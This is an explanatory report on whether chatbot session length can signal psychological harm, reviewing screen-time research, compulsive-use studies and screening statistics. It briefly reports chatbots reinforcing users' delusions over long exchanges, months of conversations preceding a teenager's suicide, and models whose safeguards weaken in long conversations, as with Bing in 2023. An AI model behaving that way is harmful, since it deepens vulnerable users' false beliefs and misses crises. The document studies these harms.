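# Session Length as a Warning Sign of Psychological Harm from Chatbots

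## What does it mean to treat session length as a sign of harm?

A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT or Character.AI, that answers people in ordinary language. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for the Virginia legislature, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and a quarter used them almost daily. Some users have become dependent on a chatbot, or have become deluded or suicidal during long exchanges with one. Lawmakers and companies have looked for a warning sign that software can easily measure, and session length, the time a person spends in one stretch of conversation, is the obvious candidate. Some products now prompt users to pause after a set time, and some laws require such prompts. According to *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026), current laws on companion chatbots treat longer sessions as an indicator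 of problematic use.

A rule that acts after two or three hours would interrupt a programmer who spends six productive hours with a chatbot fixing a faulty payment system, but it would miss someone who lost a job that morning, sends four messages in three minutes, the last of them about wanting to die, and closes the app. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article from psychiatry, notes that the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say the least.

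Two hand-picked users don't disprove the idea, though, because a sign can fail in individual cases and still be useful across millions of people. Whether this sign is useful depends on which measure of use it relies on, which harm it should warn of, and why the two would be related.

### Measures of use

Heavy use can mean at least five things. Session length is the duration of one stretch of use without a long gap, and turn count is the number of messages in it. Daily duration is a person's total minutes across all sessions that day. Frequency is how often the person comes back, and months since first use is how long ago they started. Researchers have begun to ask about these separately. Milton and colleagues asked separately about time since first use, change in use, frequency and the length of a single sitting. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao,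 Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguished daily time from account age.

Suppose Ana has talked to a chatbot for three hours every Saturday for the past year and a half while drafting a novel. Ben started using the same chatbot two months ago. He opens it eight times a day, for five minutes each time, to ask whether he has upset somebody.

| Measure | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | 180 minutes | 5 minutes |
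| Turns per session | 60 | 8 |
| Daily duration, averaged over a week | 26 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Frequency | 1 session a week | 56 sessions a week |
| Time since first use | 18 months | 2 months |

Ana is the heavier user by session length, turns per session and months of use, but Ben is heavier by daily duration and frequency. He also takes more than seven times as many turns per week as she does. A reminder set at two hours would reach Ana every Saturday but would never reach Ben, although his pattern looks much more like a compulsion.

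Real measures of chatbot use diverge in the same way. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, randomly assigned 9,586 new users of one platform to either a warm, engaging chatbot or a neutral one running on the same model. The warm version raised the number of sessions by 8.1%, total duration by 10.6% and message exchanges by 24.2%, so the effect on messages was more than twice the effect on duration.

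Studies also differ in what they count. A turn is one message, from the user or the chatbot, but *SWE-Journey* (2026), a test of coding assistants, counts a message and its reply as one turn, which halves the length of the same conversation. The end of a session is even harder to define. Li and colleagues start a new session after a 30-minute gap between exchanges. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which tracks households' web traffic, allows an hour between visits to the same ChatGPT conversation. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (2014) recommended an hour as a rule of thumb for most kinds of activity log, but advised plotting the gaps first and looking for a natural valley in their distribution. *Codified Context* (2026), a study of a programming project, counts each conversation as one session and mentions no gap. *Homebot*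 (2026), a home assistant, starts a new session every time someone says its wake word.

These choices can change which user has the longer sessions. If Ben made his eight daily visits in one evening, in a single conversation, with 40 minutes between them, he would have eight sessions of five minutes each under the 30-minute rule. Under the one-hour rule, he would have one session of five hours and 20 minutes, far longer than Ana's.

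A session can also stay open while nobody is using it. *Analysing Parallel and Passive Web Browsing Behavior* (2014) reported that idling during web sessions was very common, and that different ways of calculating it typically gave different results. With coding tools, the software can also go on working after the person has walked away. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's Claude Code tool typically worked for about 45 seconds after an instruction, but its very longest runs passed 45 minutes. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected coding sessions from real users, put the equivalent extreme at 55 minutes. The programmer's six hours may therefore include time away from the computer. They may also include very little typing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reported that people spend an average of 20 hours a week with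 Claude Code, but that a typical session contains about four instructions from the user, which is about as many messages as the person in crisis sent.

Voice is easier to time in one respect, since a service can add up the length of the audio clips. For text, it has only the times when messages were sent. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) needed one measure for both in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the interval; otherwise they counted 15 seconds. Someone who studies each of ten replies for three minutes is therefore recorded as spending two and a half minutes instead of half an hour. The researchers preferred this to counting messages because people tend to type several questions at once but speak them one at a time.

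Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula mostly misses the time people spend composing messages, so it can underestimate time spent on text chats. In the trial that Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, participants with a text chatbot averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 and 6.16 minutes for two voice versions. Some of that difference may come from the formula.

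### The harms at issue

Loneliness is the feeling of isolation, regardless of how much company a person has. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot to regulate one's feelings and being distressed when it is unavailable; the questionnaire that Fang and colleagues used covers both. Problematic use is compulsive use that the person struggles to control and that damages sleep, work or relationships. Dependence and problematic use overlap, but a person can have one without the other. Ben may feel no attachment to the chatbot but be unable to stop checking it, and another user may rely heavily on ten minutes with it every night without any disruption to the rest of their life.

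A delusion is a fixed belief that does not change in response to contrary evidence. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) take this definition from the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They prefer the term "AI delusions" to the newspapers' "AI psychosis" because psychosis also includes hallucinations and disorganised thought. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot build up and reinforce a false belief over a long exchange. The gravest harm is self-harm, including suicide. JCOTS lists more harms, including manipulation, abuse and the displacement of human relationships.

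Most of these harms develop slowly. Dependence and problematic use do so almost by definition, since a compulsion needs repetition, and loneliness tends to deepen as contact with other people decreases. Delusions usually take time as well, and Morrin describes users who drift towards them over days or weeks. But a risk of self-harm can be fully present in a single message. In a test prompt that Morrin reproduces, a user mentions losing a job and asks for a list of tall bridges. To reply safely, a chatbot has to recognise the risk immediately.

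A crisis may still follow a long history of chatbot use. Morrin recounts the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Moore and colleagues examined 391,562 messages in the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 of those messages. Measuring session length would probably have identified many of these people as heavy users, but it could not have shown which messages expressed suicidal thoughts.

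### Three claims behind a time limit

The strongest claim in favor of a time limit is that time spent with a chatbot itself causes harm. On this view, an extra hour leaves people worse off, perhaps because it replaces sleep or time with friends. Cutting that hour would then help people whether or not they are already unwell, so a limit or reminder for everybody would make sense. Supporting this claim requires evidence that changing how much time someone spends with the chatbot changes their condition.

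A more modest claim is that long sessions are a sign that someone is already struggling. A grieving person may talk to a chatbot at three in the morning because nobody else is awake. Taking the chatbot away may not help, and it might remove a comfort. A service could still use session length to decide whom to check on, but that would justify asking a question or offering support, not cutting the person off.

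Treating session length as a sign of harm means using it as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for something hard to measure. A proxy can be useful for screening without causing the harm, as long as the two occur in the same people often enough to justify a closer look. For example, nicotine stains on the fingers are a fair guide to who is at risk of lung cancer, even though removing the stains does not reduce the risk.

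The remaining claim is that long conversations make the model itself less safe. For example, it might become more likely to agree with a false belief or slower to recognise a crisis. Microsoft acted on a similar belief in 2023. According to Morrin, the company acknowledged that longer conversations with its Bing chatbot were more likely to depart from the intended tone, and it temporarily capped the length of sessions. If the claim is right, a company can address the problem without knowing anything about the user's state of mind, by capping conversations, restarting them or building a model that stays safe in long ones.

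For this last purpose, what matters is how much earlier text the model still has to work from, and minutes measure that poorly. On the platform that Li and colleagues studied, each user has a single thread that never closes, so a half-hour break counts as the start of a new session even though the model can still have the old text. *Homebot* clears a spoken session once it ends, so the same pause would remove much more of the earlier text there.

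All three claims can be true of one person. A man who cannot sleep may turn to a chatbot because he feels low, feel worse because he then loses more sleep, and by four in the morning be talking to a model whose safeguards have weakened. But each claim implies something different about what a pause would do for him. If the long hours are harming him, a pause helps directly. If they are only a symptom, he needs something besides the pause. If the model has deteriorated, he needs a new conversation when he returns.

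### Terms for weighing the evidence

Two quantities correlate when they tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to rise as the other falls. A positive correlation between hours of chatbot use and loneliness would mean that heavier users are lonelier on average, though there could be many exceptions.

Studies often report the size of such a relationship as a standardised coefficient, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores around their average). It is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome differs when the other quantity is one standard deviation higher or, in an experiment, between the treated and comparison groups. These coefficients can sound larger than the differences they describe. Loneliness scores at the start of the trial by Fang and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 4, so a standardised coefficient of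 0.10 would mean a difference of about 0.08 points.

A correlation between session length and harm doesn't show why the two are related. A third factor may cause both, which is called confounding. For instance, losing a job can lower a person's mood and leave them with empty days that they fill with chatting. In reverse causation, the harm leads to the chatbot use, as when lonely people seek out a chatbot. Each can also cause the other. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which loneliness was both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use.

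Zhao and colleagues point out that observation alone cannot separate a chatbot's effects from differences between people that existed beforehand. Experiments that introduce people to a chatbot avoid this problem but cover only new users. Zhao and colleagues therefore randomly assigned existing users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except how long they are asked to stop.

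Long conversations can also look more troubled than short ones just because they contain more messages. Phang and colleagues used software to look for emotional signs in each message, and marked a whole conversation if the software found a sign in any message. Suppose such software wrongly flags one harmless message in a hundred, independently each time. A conversation of four harmless messages then has about a 4% chance of being marked, and one of 200 has about an 87% chance. Phang and colleagues describe this bias and a correction for it, which estimates how often a fixed-size sample of the messages would contain a flagged one.

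A service might flag everyone whose session passes three hours. The rule's sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, so it falls when the rule misses someone at risk who sent only four messages. Its specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag, so it falls when the rule flags a programmer who had a long session but is not at risk. Neither figure depends on why long sessions and risk go together, so the rule could do well on both even if time spent chatting harmed nobody.

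The base rate is the share of all users who have the condition. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged users who are actually at risk, and a company needs to know it before interrupting anyone. This value falls as the base rate falls, so when a condition is rare, even a rule with high sensitivity and specificity can flag mostly people who are well.

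## How closely do hours of screen use track well-being?

People worried that long hours of television, video games and social media were harmful well before they worried about chatbots, and researchers have studied the use of these older media in very large groups. Most of these studies measure hours per day or week, not the length of a single sitting, so they can't show how much a three-hour session would indicate about a chatbot user. But they do show how closely total time on older media has tracked well-being.

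Researchers usually express the relationship as a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so an r of 0.10 means a share of 1% and an r of 0.30 means 9%. A meta-analysis averages such results across many studies.

### The size of the correlation

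*Association of Screen Time With Physical and Mental Health in University Students* (Wu, Eades and Hoyle, 2026) pooled 82 studies with 161,340 participants. In the 38 samples with a mental health result, the correlation between screen time and poorer mental health averaged 0.176 (95% confidence interval 0.124 to 0.227). Screen time therefore accounted for about 3% of the variation in mental health. Wu and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.10 as relatively small and 0.20 as typical, based on hundreds of earlier meta-analytic correlations in psychology.

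Wu and colleagues report an I² of 97.6%, which means that nearly all of the variation in results came from real differences between studies rather than chance. They also estimated that the true correlation in a new, similar study would probably fall between −0.18 and 0.49 for all health outcomes together, including sleep and eye problems. The range includes negative values, so in some student populations the heavier screen users may be healthier.

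The choice of outcome explains a little of this. The correlation was 0.230 for depression but only 0.040 for general well-being, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The type of screen use and the students' age and sex made no detectable difference to the overall result. Wu and colleagues suggest that total hours may hide differences in the timing, purpose and content of use.

The figure of 0.176 may also be somewhat too high. When a sample had results for both mental and physical health, Wu and colleagues kept only the larger correlation, so the mental health average leaves out samples where the link with physical health was stronger. All but five of the studies measured students at a single point in time. The reviewers rate the evidence as very low certainty for every outcome.

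Other estimates are similar. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) cites earlier meta-analyses that put the correlation between time on social media and depression at 0.11 to 0.17. It also cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.32 between problematic use and depression.

### Which comes first?

A correlation measured at a single point in time can't show whether screen use affects well-being or the reverse. Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, can at least show which tends to come first. Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, combined 153 such studies of 115 groups of children and adolescents. Social media use correlated with depression (r = 0.09), though results for social and emotional outcomes again varied widely between studies (I² above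 70%). Those who played more video games were more aggressive (r = 0.16) but also did slightly better on attention and planning (r = 0.10).

Following children over time doesn't by itself show whether screen use worsens well-being or poor well-being increases screen use. Suppose a girl is already depressed at 12, spends a lot of time online because of it, and is still depressed at 14. Unless researchers account for her depression at 12, her online hours will seem to predict her depression at 14. Only about a fifth of the effects that Teague and colleagues extracted included this adjustment. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis on associations between digital media*, Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, noted that children who are already struggling may spend more time on social media. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University,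 said there that even at face value, screen time might predict 1% or less of mental health outcomes. His figure is consistent with a correlation of 0.09, which corresponds to about 0.8% of the variance.

Roberta Pires Vasconcellos and colleagues pooled 117 longitudinal studies of children under 10 to test whether earlier screen use predicts later emotional or behavioural problems, and whether earlier problems predict later screen use (Dolan, 2025, *Study of 292,000 children finds screen use both predicts and follows emotional struggles*). Each study had measured both screen use and problems at least twice, six months or more apart. The researchers tested both directions in one model, which allowed for the tendency of each measure to stay the same over time.

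The standardised coefficient was 0.06 both from screen use to later problems and from problems to later screen use. The coefficients for gaming were much larger, at 0.32 from gaming to later problems and 0.44 from problems to later gaming. Confounding remains possible, since a stressed parent might both allow more screen time and have a more anxious child.

Heavy screen use is a more useful warning sign because it can both cause distress and result from it, but a limit on screen time would address only the distress that screens cause. Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, told Dolan that parents should treat heavy use as a possible red flag and "ask why they're there, not just how long they've been on."

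The two reviews differ on whether any effect builds up over time. Vasconcellos and colleagues found that the effect of screen use on later problems more than doubled when the measurements were over four years apart. Teague and colleagues found that the link between social media and depression was strongest within a year and much weaker after that. The first review covers younger children and all screens, which may explain the difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

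### What happens when people cut back?

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of social media use on well-being from the effect of well-being on use. Several groups have pooled trials in which some people used social media less while others carried on as usual. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) covers well-being in general, while May and colleagues looked only at depression. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a 2026 preprint, covers several outcomes and restrictions of at least 24 hours. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covers only trials in which people gave up social media entirely. The effects are given in Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, and positive numbers indicate improvement.

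| Meta-analysis | Studies | Participants | Average effect of cutting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | 7,160 | 0.22 for depression, 0.19 for anxiety, 0.36 for well-being |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles | 5,544 | 0.17 for well-being, positive and negative measures combined |
| May and colleagues | 10 | 1,491 | 0.28 for depression, or 0.25 after a correction for unpublished results |
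| *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* | 10 | 4,674 | No significant effect on positive mood, negative mood or life satisfaction |

An effect of 0.22 means the average participant who cut back ended up better off than about 59% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The results again varied between trials, with an I² of 47% in the review by May and colleagues and above 75% for several outcomes in the preprint. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) also found a small benefit across 20 trials.

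These results are the best support for the claim that time itself does harm, at least for social media. But participants know they are cutting back and rate their own mood, so some of the improvement may come from expecting to feel better. The participants were mostly young women, typically students, and most trials in the preprint lasted one to three weeks. Burnell and colleagues conclude that their results only weakly support restricting use, and they recommend studying how social media affects people instead of broadly limiting time.

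Researchers also disagree about how long a break from social media has to last. Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found no effect distinguishable from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, objected that Ferguson had not tested whether the length of the reduction mattered. A blog post, *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, split Ferguson's figures by length and got average effects of −0.18 for one day, 0.02 for one week and 0.20 for several weeks. On that reading, people feel worse at first and better later, and these effects cancel out when all lengths are averaged together.

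The preprint also found larger effects on depression in longer trials, but May and colleagues found no significant effect of trial length, and Burnell and colleagues found no consistent one. Researchers have mostly tested reductions that last for days or weeks, which are very different from a pause of a few minutes after a long session.

### The specification-curve dispute

The best-known argument about the size of the relationship began with a 2019 paper by Orben and Andrew Przybylski, a version of which appears in Orben's thesis chapter *Improving Transparency*. They used three surveys, two American and one British, with a combined 355,358 adolescents. Earlier researchers had drawn conflicting conclusions from such surveys, sometimes from the same data. Orben attributes the conflict to the large number of questions in the surveys, which researchers can analyse in a huge number of reasonable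 ways, while readers see only the one the researcher chose.

One of the American surveys, for example, has five questions about sadness and suicide and two about screens. A researcher could average any combination of the five, which gives 31 possible measures of well-being, and could use the two screen questions separately or together, which gives three measures of technology use. The researcher could then compare each pair of measures with or without control variables such as family background. That makes 186 possible analyses, and the larger surveys allow millions.

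In a specification curve analysis, researchers run every analysis they could defend and report all the results, so readers can see whether a finding depends on a few particular choices. Orben ran this kind of analysis on teenagers' screen use and, for comparison, on other parts of their lives, such as sleep and eating breakfast. The comparisons address a separate problem, which is that in a large sample even a correlation below 0.01 can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

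Orben found that technology use was negatively associated with well-being but explained at most 0.4% of its variation, equivalent to an r of about 0.06. Orben concluded that such effects were probably too small to justify changing policy.

Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and others have disputed this line of work more than once. *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (Twenge, Blake and colleagues, 2020) responds to a related paper by Orben and Przybylski that used time diaries, in which teenagers record what they do during the day. Its central objection is that a linear correlation can hide a curved relationship. If well-being stays flat or rises slightly up to an hour or two of use and then drops, a straight line through the data will slope only gently, even if the heaviest users are doing badly. In Irish data, 12.0% of heavy weekday screen users had adjustment problems, compared with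 6.4% of light users. In British data, heavy social media users were about twice as likely as light users to be depressed, and the pattern was clearest among girls.

Twenge and colleagues also objected to several choices that can shrink a correlation. Four-fifths of the variables in the diary analysis recorded only whether a teenager had done an activity, not for how long. The analysis combined social media with television and phone calls, and girls with boys. It also controlled for things that screen use might affect, such as a parent's distress. If a teenager's heavy use upsets the parents, and their distress then harms the teenager, controlling for parental distress removes part of the effect of screen use.

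The objection about controls matters for learning how screens affect people, but it matters less for using screen time as a warning sign. A company that flags heavy users knows nothing about their parents' distress and doesn't need to, because the uncontrolled correlation determines how many of the flagged users are struggling. The objection about curves is directly relevant to a warning sign, because any time limit singles out the heaviest users.

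The dispute continued in April 2020, when Twenge, Haidt and colleagues criticised the original paper in *Underestimating digital media harm* and Orben and Przybylski replied. In their reply, Orben and Przybylski plotted well-being against both technology use and listening to music, again comparing screen use with another ordinary activity.

### Is moderate use harmless?

Przybylski and Netta Weinstein proposed a version of the curve in 2017, called the Goldilocks hypothesis. It holds that moderate screen use does no harm and that only high use goes with lower well-being. Orben describes their study of British adolescents as high quality, and reports that moderate use showed no correlation with well-being while very high use possibly showed a small negative one. Twenge and colleagues accept much of this, and say that light users, not people who abstain, tend to have the highest well-being.

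Later findings partly agree. *The associations between screen time and mental health in adolescents* (Santos, Mendes and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 577,475 adolescents in 42 countries in which the negative associations began above 60 minutes a day for girls and 75 minutes for boys. It also describes a smaller Swedish study in which only girls with at least five hours of screen time a day were significantly more anxious than those with up to two hours. Vasconcellos and colleagues found no significant association in either direction among children who stayed within screen-time guidelines. But May and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which each additional daily hour on social media raised the likelihood of depressive symptoms in adolescents by 13%, which suggests a steady increase rather than a safe range.

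The missing association among light users is weaker evidence than it may seem, because children within the guidelines differ by perhaps an hour or two a day, and a correlation is harder to detect when one variable barely changes. The studies' estimates of the turning point also range from one hour to five, so even a company that accepted the Goldilocks hypothesis would not find an agreed number in them to build into a product.

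### Errors in reported time

All 82 studies in the review by Wu and colleagues relied on students' own estimates of their screen time. Two kinds of error in these estimates bias the correlation with well-being in opposite directions.

Random error in reported hours weakens the observed correlation between screen use and well-being. If people misjudge their hours in ways unrelated to their mood, some light users are counted as heavy users and some heavy users as light, which blurs the difference between the groups. The observed correlation then equals the true correlation multiplied by the correlation between reported and actual hours. If the true correlation between hours and low mood is 0.20, and reported hours correlate with actual hours at 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of 0.10.

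Biased error in self-reported screen time can strengthen the correlation between use and unhappiness, or even create it. Two students might each spend four hours a day on their phones. One is unhappy, feels guilty about the phone and reports six hours, while the other reports four. Across thousands of such pairs, higher reported use would correlate with unhappiness even though actual use was identical.

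Researchers disagree about how closely people's estimates of their screen use match better records. In the Irish data, Orben and Przybylski found a correlation of only 0.18 between teenagers' general estimates and their time diaries. Twenge and colleagues pointed out that many of the questions covered different activities from the diaries, and that the correlation was 0.33 for weekday gaming, which both methods covered. They consider that strong, since the diary recorded one weekday and the estimate was for a typical one. They also found similar associations with well-being with either measure, which is some evidence against a large bias in the estimates.

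Teague and colleagues found hints of both kinds of error. The negative link between social media use and positive development was stronger when devices recorded the use, which would be expected if random error in self-reports weakens the correlation. But the link with depression was weaker when clinicians or research staff assessed it than when children rated themselves, so some of the correlation may come from how children answer questions. These comparisons rest on few studies.

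A chatbot company can use its own records to measure how long people spend chatting. These measurements don't depend on users' memories, so they might track well-being more closely than survey answers about time spent. The company still has to decide how to count idle time and gaps between messages.

### What a weak correlation means for picking people out

A service might try to find the 5% of its users with the lowest well-being by flagging the 5% with the most hours. If hours were unrelated to well-being, 5% of the flagged users would be in the worst-off group by chance. If we assume that the two follow a bivariate normal distribution, the correlation between them determines how much the groups overlap, and so how much flagging improves on chance. In this distribution, hours and well-being each follow a bell curve, and the straight-line relationship between them is equally strong at every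 level of use.

| Correlation between hours and low well-being | In the worst-off 5%, per 1,000 of the heaviest 5% of users | In the worst-off 5%, per 1,000 of the lightest 5% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.063 (0.4% of variation) | 65 | 38 |
| 0.10 | 74 | 32 |
| 0.176 | 97 | 21 |
| 0.30 | 143 | 9 |

At a correlation of 0.10, about 7% of the heaviest users are in the worst-off group. At 0.176, the average that Wu and colleagues found for mental health, about 10% are. At that higher correlation, in a service with 100,000 users, the rule would flag 5,000 people, of whom about 485 would be among the worst off and about 4,515 would not. It would also miss about 4,515 of the 5,000 worst-off users.

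The rule would still work poorly with a lower threshold. If the service flagged the heavier half of its users at the same correlation, it would catch about 64% of the worst-off group, but only about 6% of those flagged would be in that group. Better records would help somewhat, but even if they raised the correlation to 0.30, about six in seven of the heaviest users would still be outside the worst-off group.

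The table also shows why the two sides of the specification-curve dispute could describe similar data so differently. If screen use accounts for 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which Orben considers too little to justify a change in policy, the heaviest users are about 1.7 times as likely as the lightest to be among the worst off. At a correlation of 0.10, they are more than twice as likely. A very small correlation is therefore compatible with a doubled risk among heavy users, even if the relationship is linear.

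If the relationship is curved, the heaviest users could fare worse than the table implies, but in real data most of them would still be wrongly flagged. In the Irish data, 88% of heavy users had no adjustment problems. Santos and colleagues describe a British study in which 29% of girls who spent more than three hours a day on social media had harmed themselves in the past year, compared with 19% of girls who spent less than an hour. That difference is serious, but the heavy group had only 92 girls and the light group had 852, so about 27 heavy users and about 162 light users had harmed themselves. A service that checked only on the heavy users would have missed six times as many of these girls in the light group alone as it found.

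Even though hours are a poor guide to any one person's well-being, screen time could still matter for a population. If cutting back makes people slightly better off on average, the total benefit across billions of social media users could be large. The 2026 preprint on social media restriction estimates that a short-term reduction worldwide could plausibly relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. That estimate needs a lot of caution because it applies effects from short trials, mostly of college-aged people, to the whole world. A chapter in the World Happiness Report (2026) makes a broader case about populations, using seven lines of evidence, including reduction experiments, to argue that social media is not reasonably safe for children and adolescents. Even if that argument is right, it doesn't provide a way to tell from a user's hours whether that user needs help.

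### From screens to chatbots

If session length correlates with harm at 0.10 or 0.20, a time limit will flag mostly people who are well, whether they are using a chatbot or watching television. Measuring the correlation for chatbots requires studies of chatbot users, and there are reasons to think it could be higher or lower than for television.

Some explanations for harm from screens apply better to chatbots than others do. Wu and colleagues mention that people on social media compare themselves with others who seem to be doing better, and May and colleagues mention the fear of missing out. Neither is an obvious risk in a private conversation with a chatbot. Lost sleep and less time with other people are obvious risks there too, since someone who is on a screen for an hour at two in the morning loses the same sleep whatever they use it for.

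People also use screens to cope with distress, and chatbots may attract more of this use because they reply to what a lonely person tells them. Long chatbot use would then be a better sign of existing distress than long hours of television. But people spend long sessions with chatbots on programming and other work too, which would make session length a less reliable sign.

Thresholds from the screen literature don't transfer to chatbots. The 60- and 75-minute thresholds in the study of 42 countries covered nearly all screen use in a day, whereas participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged four to six minutes a day with their chatbots. We also can't infer from trials of giving up social media what people lose when they give up a chatbot, particularly if it was the only thing they confided in.

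The claim that long conversations make the model less safe has no equivalent for television, because a programme stays the same however long someone watches. A social media feed adapts to what its users click on. A chatbot adapts more, because it composes each reply from the conversation so far, so a long exchange can change its later replies. A chatbot service also has the text of the conversation, so it can look for signs of distress directly instead of inferring them from session length.

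## Does compulsive use predict harm better than hours do?

Some researchers argue that compulsive use, also called addictive or problematic use, predicts harm much better than hours do. Someone who plays a game for only 40 minutes a day may keep failing to cut down and become agitated without it, while someone else can play for four hours and stop easily when dinner is ready. Only the first person's pattern is what these researchers mean by compulsive use.

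### How questionnaires measure loss of control

Most questionnaires about compulsive screen use adapt the criteria for addiction to drugs or gambling. Remondi, La Tona and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Longitudinal Associations Between Problematic Social Media Use and Emotional Symptoms*, used a scale with six items, one for each of these signs:

- salience, meaning that the activity dominates the person's thoughts
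- mood modification, such as using social media to forget personal problems
- tolerance, or needing more and more of it
- withdrawal, or distress when it is unavailable
- conflict with other people or with duties
- relapse after trying to cut down

*Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder‐Symptoms, Social Media Use Intensity, and Social Media Use* (Boer, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) used a similar scale of nine yes-or-no questions, which also covers lying about use and losing interest in hobbies.

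Neither scale includes hours. Boer and colleagues measured the amount of use separately, by how often adolescents checked social networks, sent messages and responded to posts. Adolescents who usually used social media more also tended to report more problems with it, but the correlation was only 0.40. Ana, who spends three hours with a chatbot every Saturday, might answer no to all nine questions if they were about chatbots. Ben's answers would depend on whether he had tried and failed to stop his 56 weekly visits.

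### Addictive use and suicidal behaviour

*Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) followed 4,285 American children in the 21-site Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study for four years from an average age of 10. In the second, third and fourth years, the children rated statements about addictive use of social media, phones and video games. One was "I have been unable to reduce my phone use," quoted in Techno Sapiens' newsletter post *Screen "addiction" and mental health*.

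Xiao and colleagues then used a statistical model to group children whose scores followed similar paths, or "trajectories", over time. The shares below come from the Techno Sapiens post, except the low group's, which is the remainder after subtracting the others from 100%.

| Type of screen use | Low | Increasing | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Mobile phones | 26% | 25% | 49% |
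| Video games | 59% | No such group | 41% |

By the fourth year, 5.1% of the children had attempted suicide or prepared to, and 17.9% had had suicidal thoughts. After adjustment for other differences, children whose addictive use of social media was increasing were 2.14 times as likely to have shown suicidal behaviour as those in the low group (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.85), and those in the high group were 2.39 times as likely (1.66 to 3.43). High addictive use of phones and video games also predicted suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Differences in general symptoms were smaller. The largest difference in anxiety and depression was about a fifth of a standard deviation, between children with high and low addictive use of video games.

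Total screen time at the start of the study predicted none of these outcomes. In a New York Times report that The Star republished as *Real risk to youth mental health is ‘addictive use’, not screen time* (2025), Xiao said addictive use "is actually the root cause, instead of time."

The study can't support that causal claim, as the same report acknowledges. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at addictive screen use*, Amy Orben suggested that poor self-control might lead to both compulsive use and poor mental health. Traits that precede heavy screen use do seem to matter. In the same cohort, *Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use* (Grund and Luciana, 2025) found that one form of impulsivity at ages 9 to 10 predicted longer screen time at 12 to 15.

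The comparison with hours was also uneven, because Xiao and colleagues used screen time from when the children were about 10 but tracked addictive use until the year they measured outcomes. According to Techno Sapiens, the children's average time on social media rose from 7 minutes a day at age 10 to 70 minutes at 14. Jean Twenge told the New York Times that screen time at 10 is probably very different from screen time at 14. Jason Nagata, a paediatrics researcher, was unsurprised that some associations had faded over four years.

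Hours do predict suicidal thoughts or behaviour in some studies that had a shorter follow-up or measured hours repeatedly. *Digital Media Use and Screen Time Exposure Among Youths* reports that, among 11,633 children from the same American cohort, each additional daily hour of screen time predicted 9% higher odds of suicidal behaviour two years later, which works out to about 41% for four extra hours. *Trajectories of Screen Time across Adolescence* tracked hours over several years, much as Xiao and colleagues tracked addictive use. Adolescents whose gaming and online chatting or surfing both increased had more suicidal thoughts at age 20 than those with low or moderate screen use, even after adjustment for their earlier thoughts. Xiao and colleagues showed that hours at age 10 are a poor guide to risk at 14, but they didn't show that current hours are uninformative.

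Long hours may also do harm by leading to compulsive use. *Screen time and manic symptoms in early adolescents*, another analysis of the American cohort, found that screen time predicted manic symptoms two years later. Problematic social media use, measured in between, accounted statistically for 48% of that association, and problematic gaming for 58% (the two shares overlap, so they total more than 100%). If compulsive use is a step between long hours and harm, long hours could be an early sign and compulsive use a later, more specific one.

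Even with a doubled risk, addictive use is a weak guide to which children are in danger. If we apply the two risk ratios for social media directly to the groups in the table, about 7.5% of the children with high or increasing scores had shown suicidal behaviour, compared with 3.4% of the low group. Screening for high or increasing scores would flag about 1,757 children, of whom roughly 132 had shown suicidal behaviour, and miss about 86 others who had. Repeating the questionnaire would help, because a single early check would miss children whose scores rose later.

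### Duration and problematic use in the same meta-analysis

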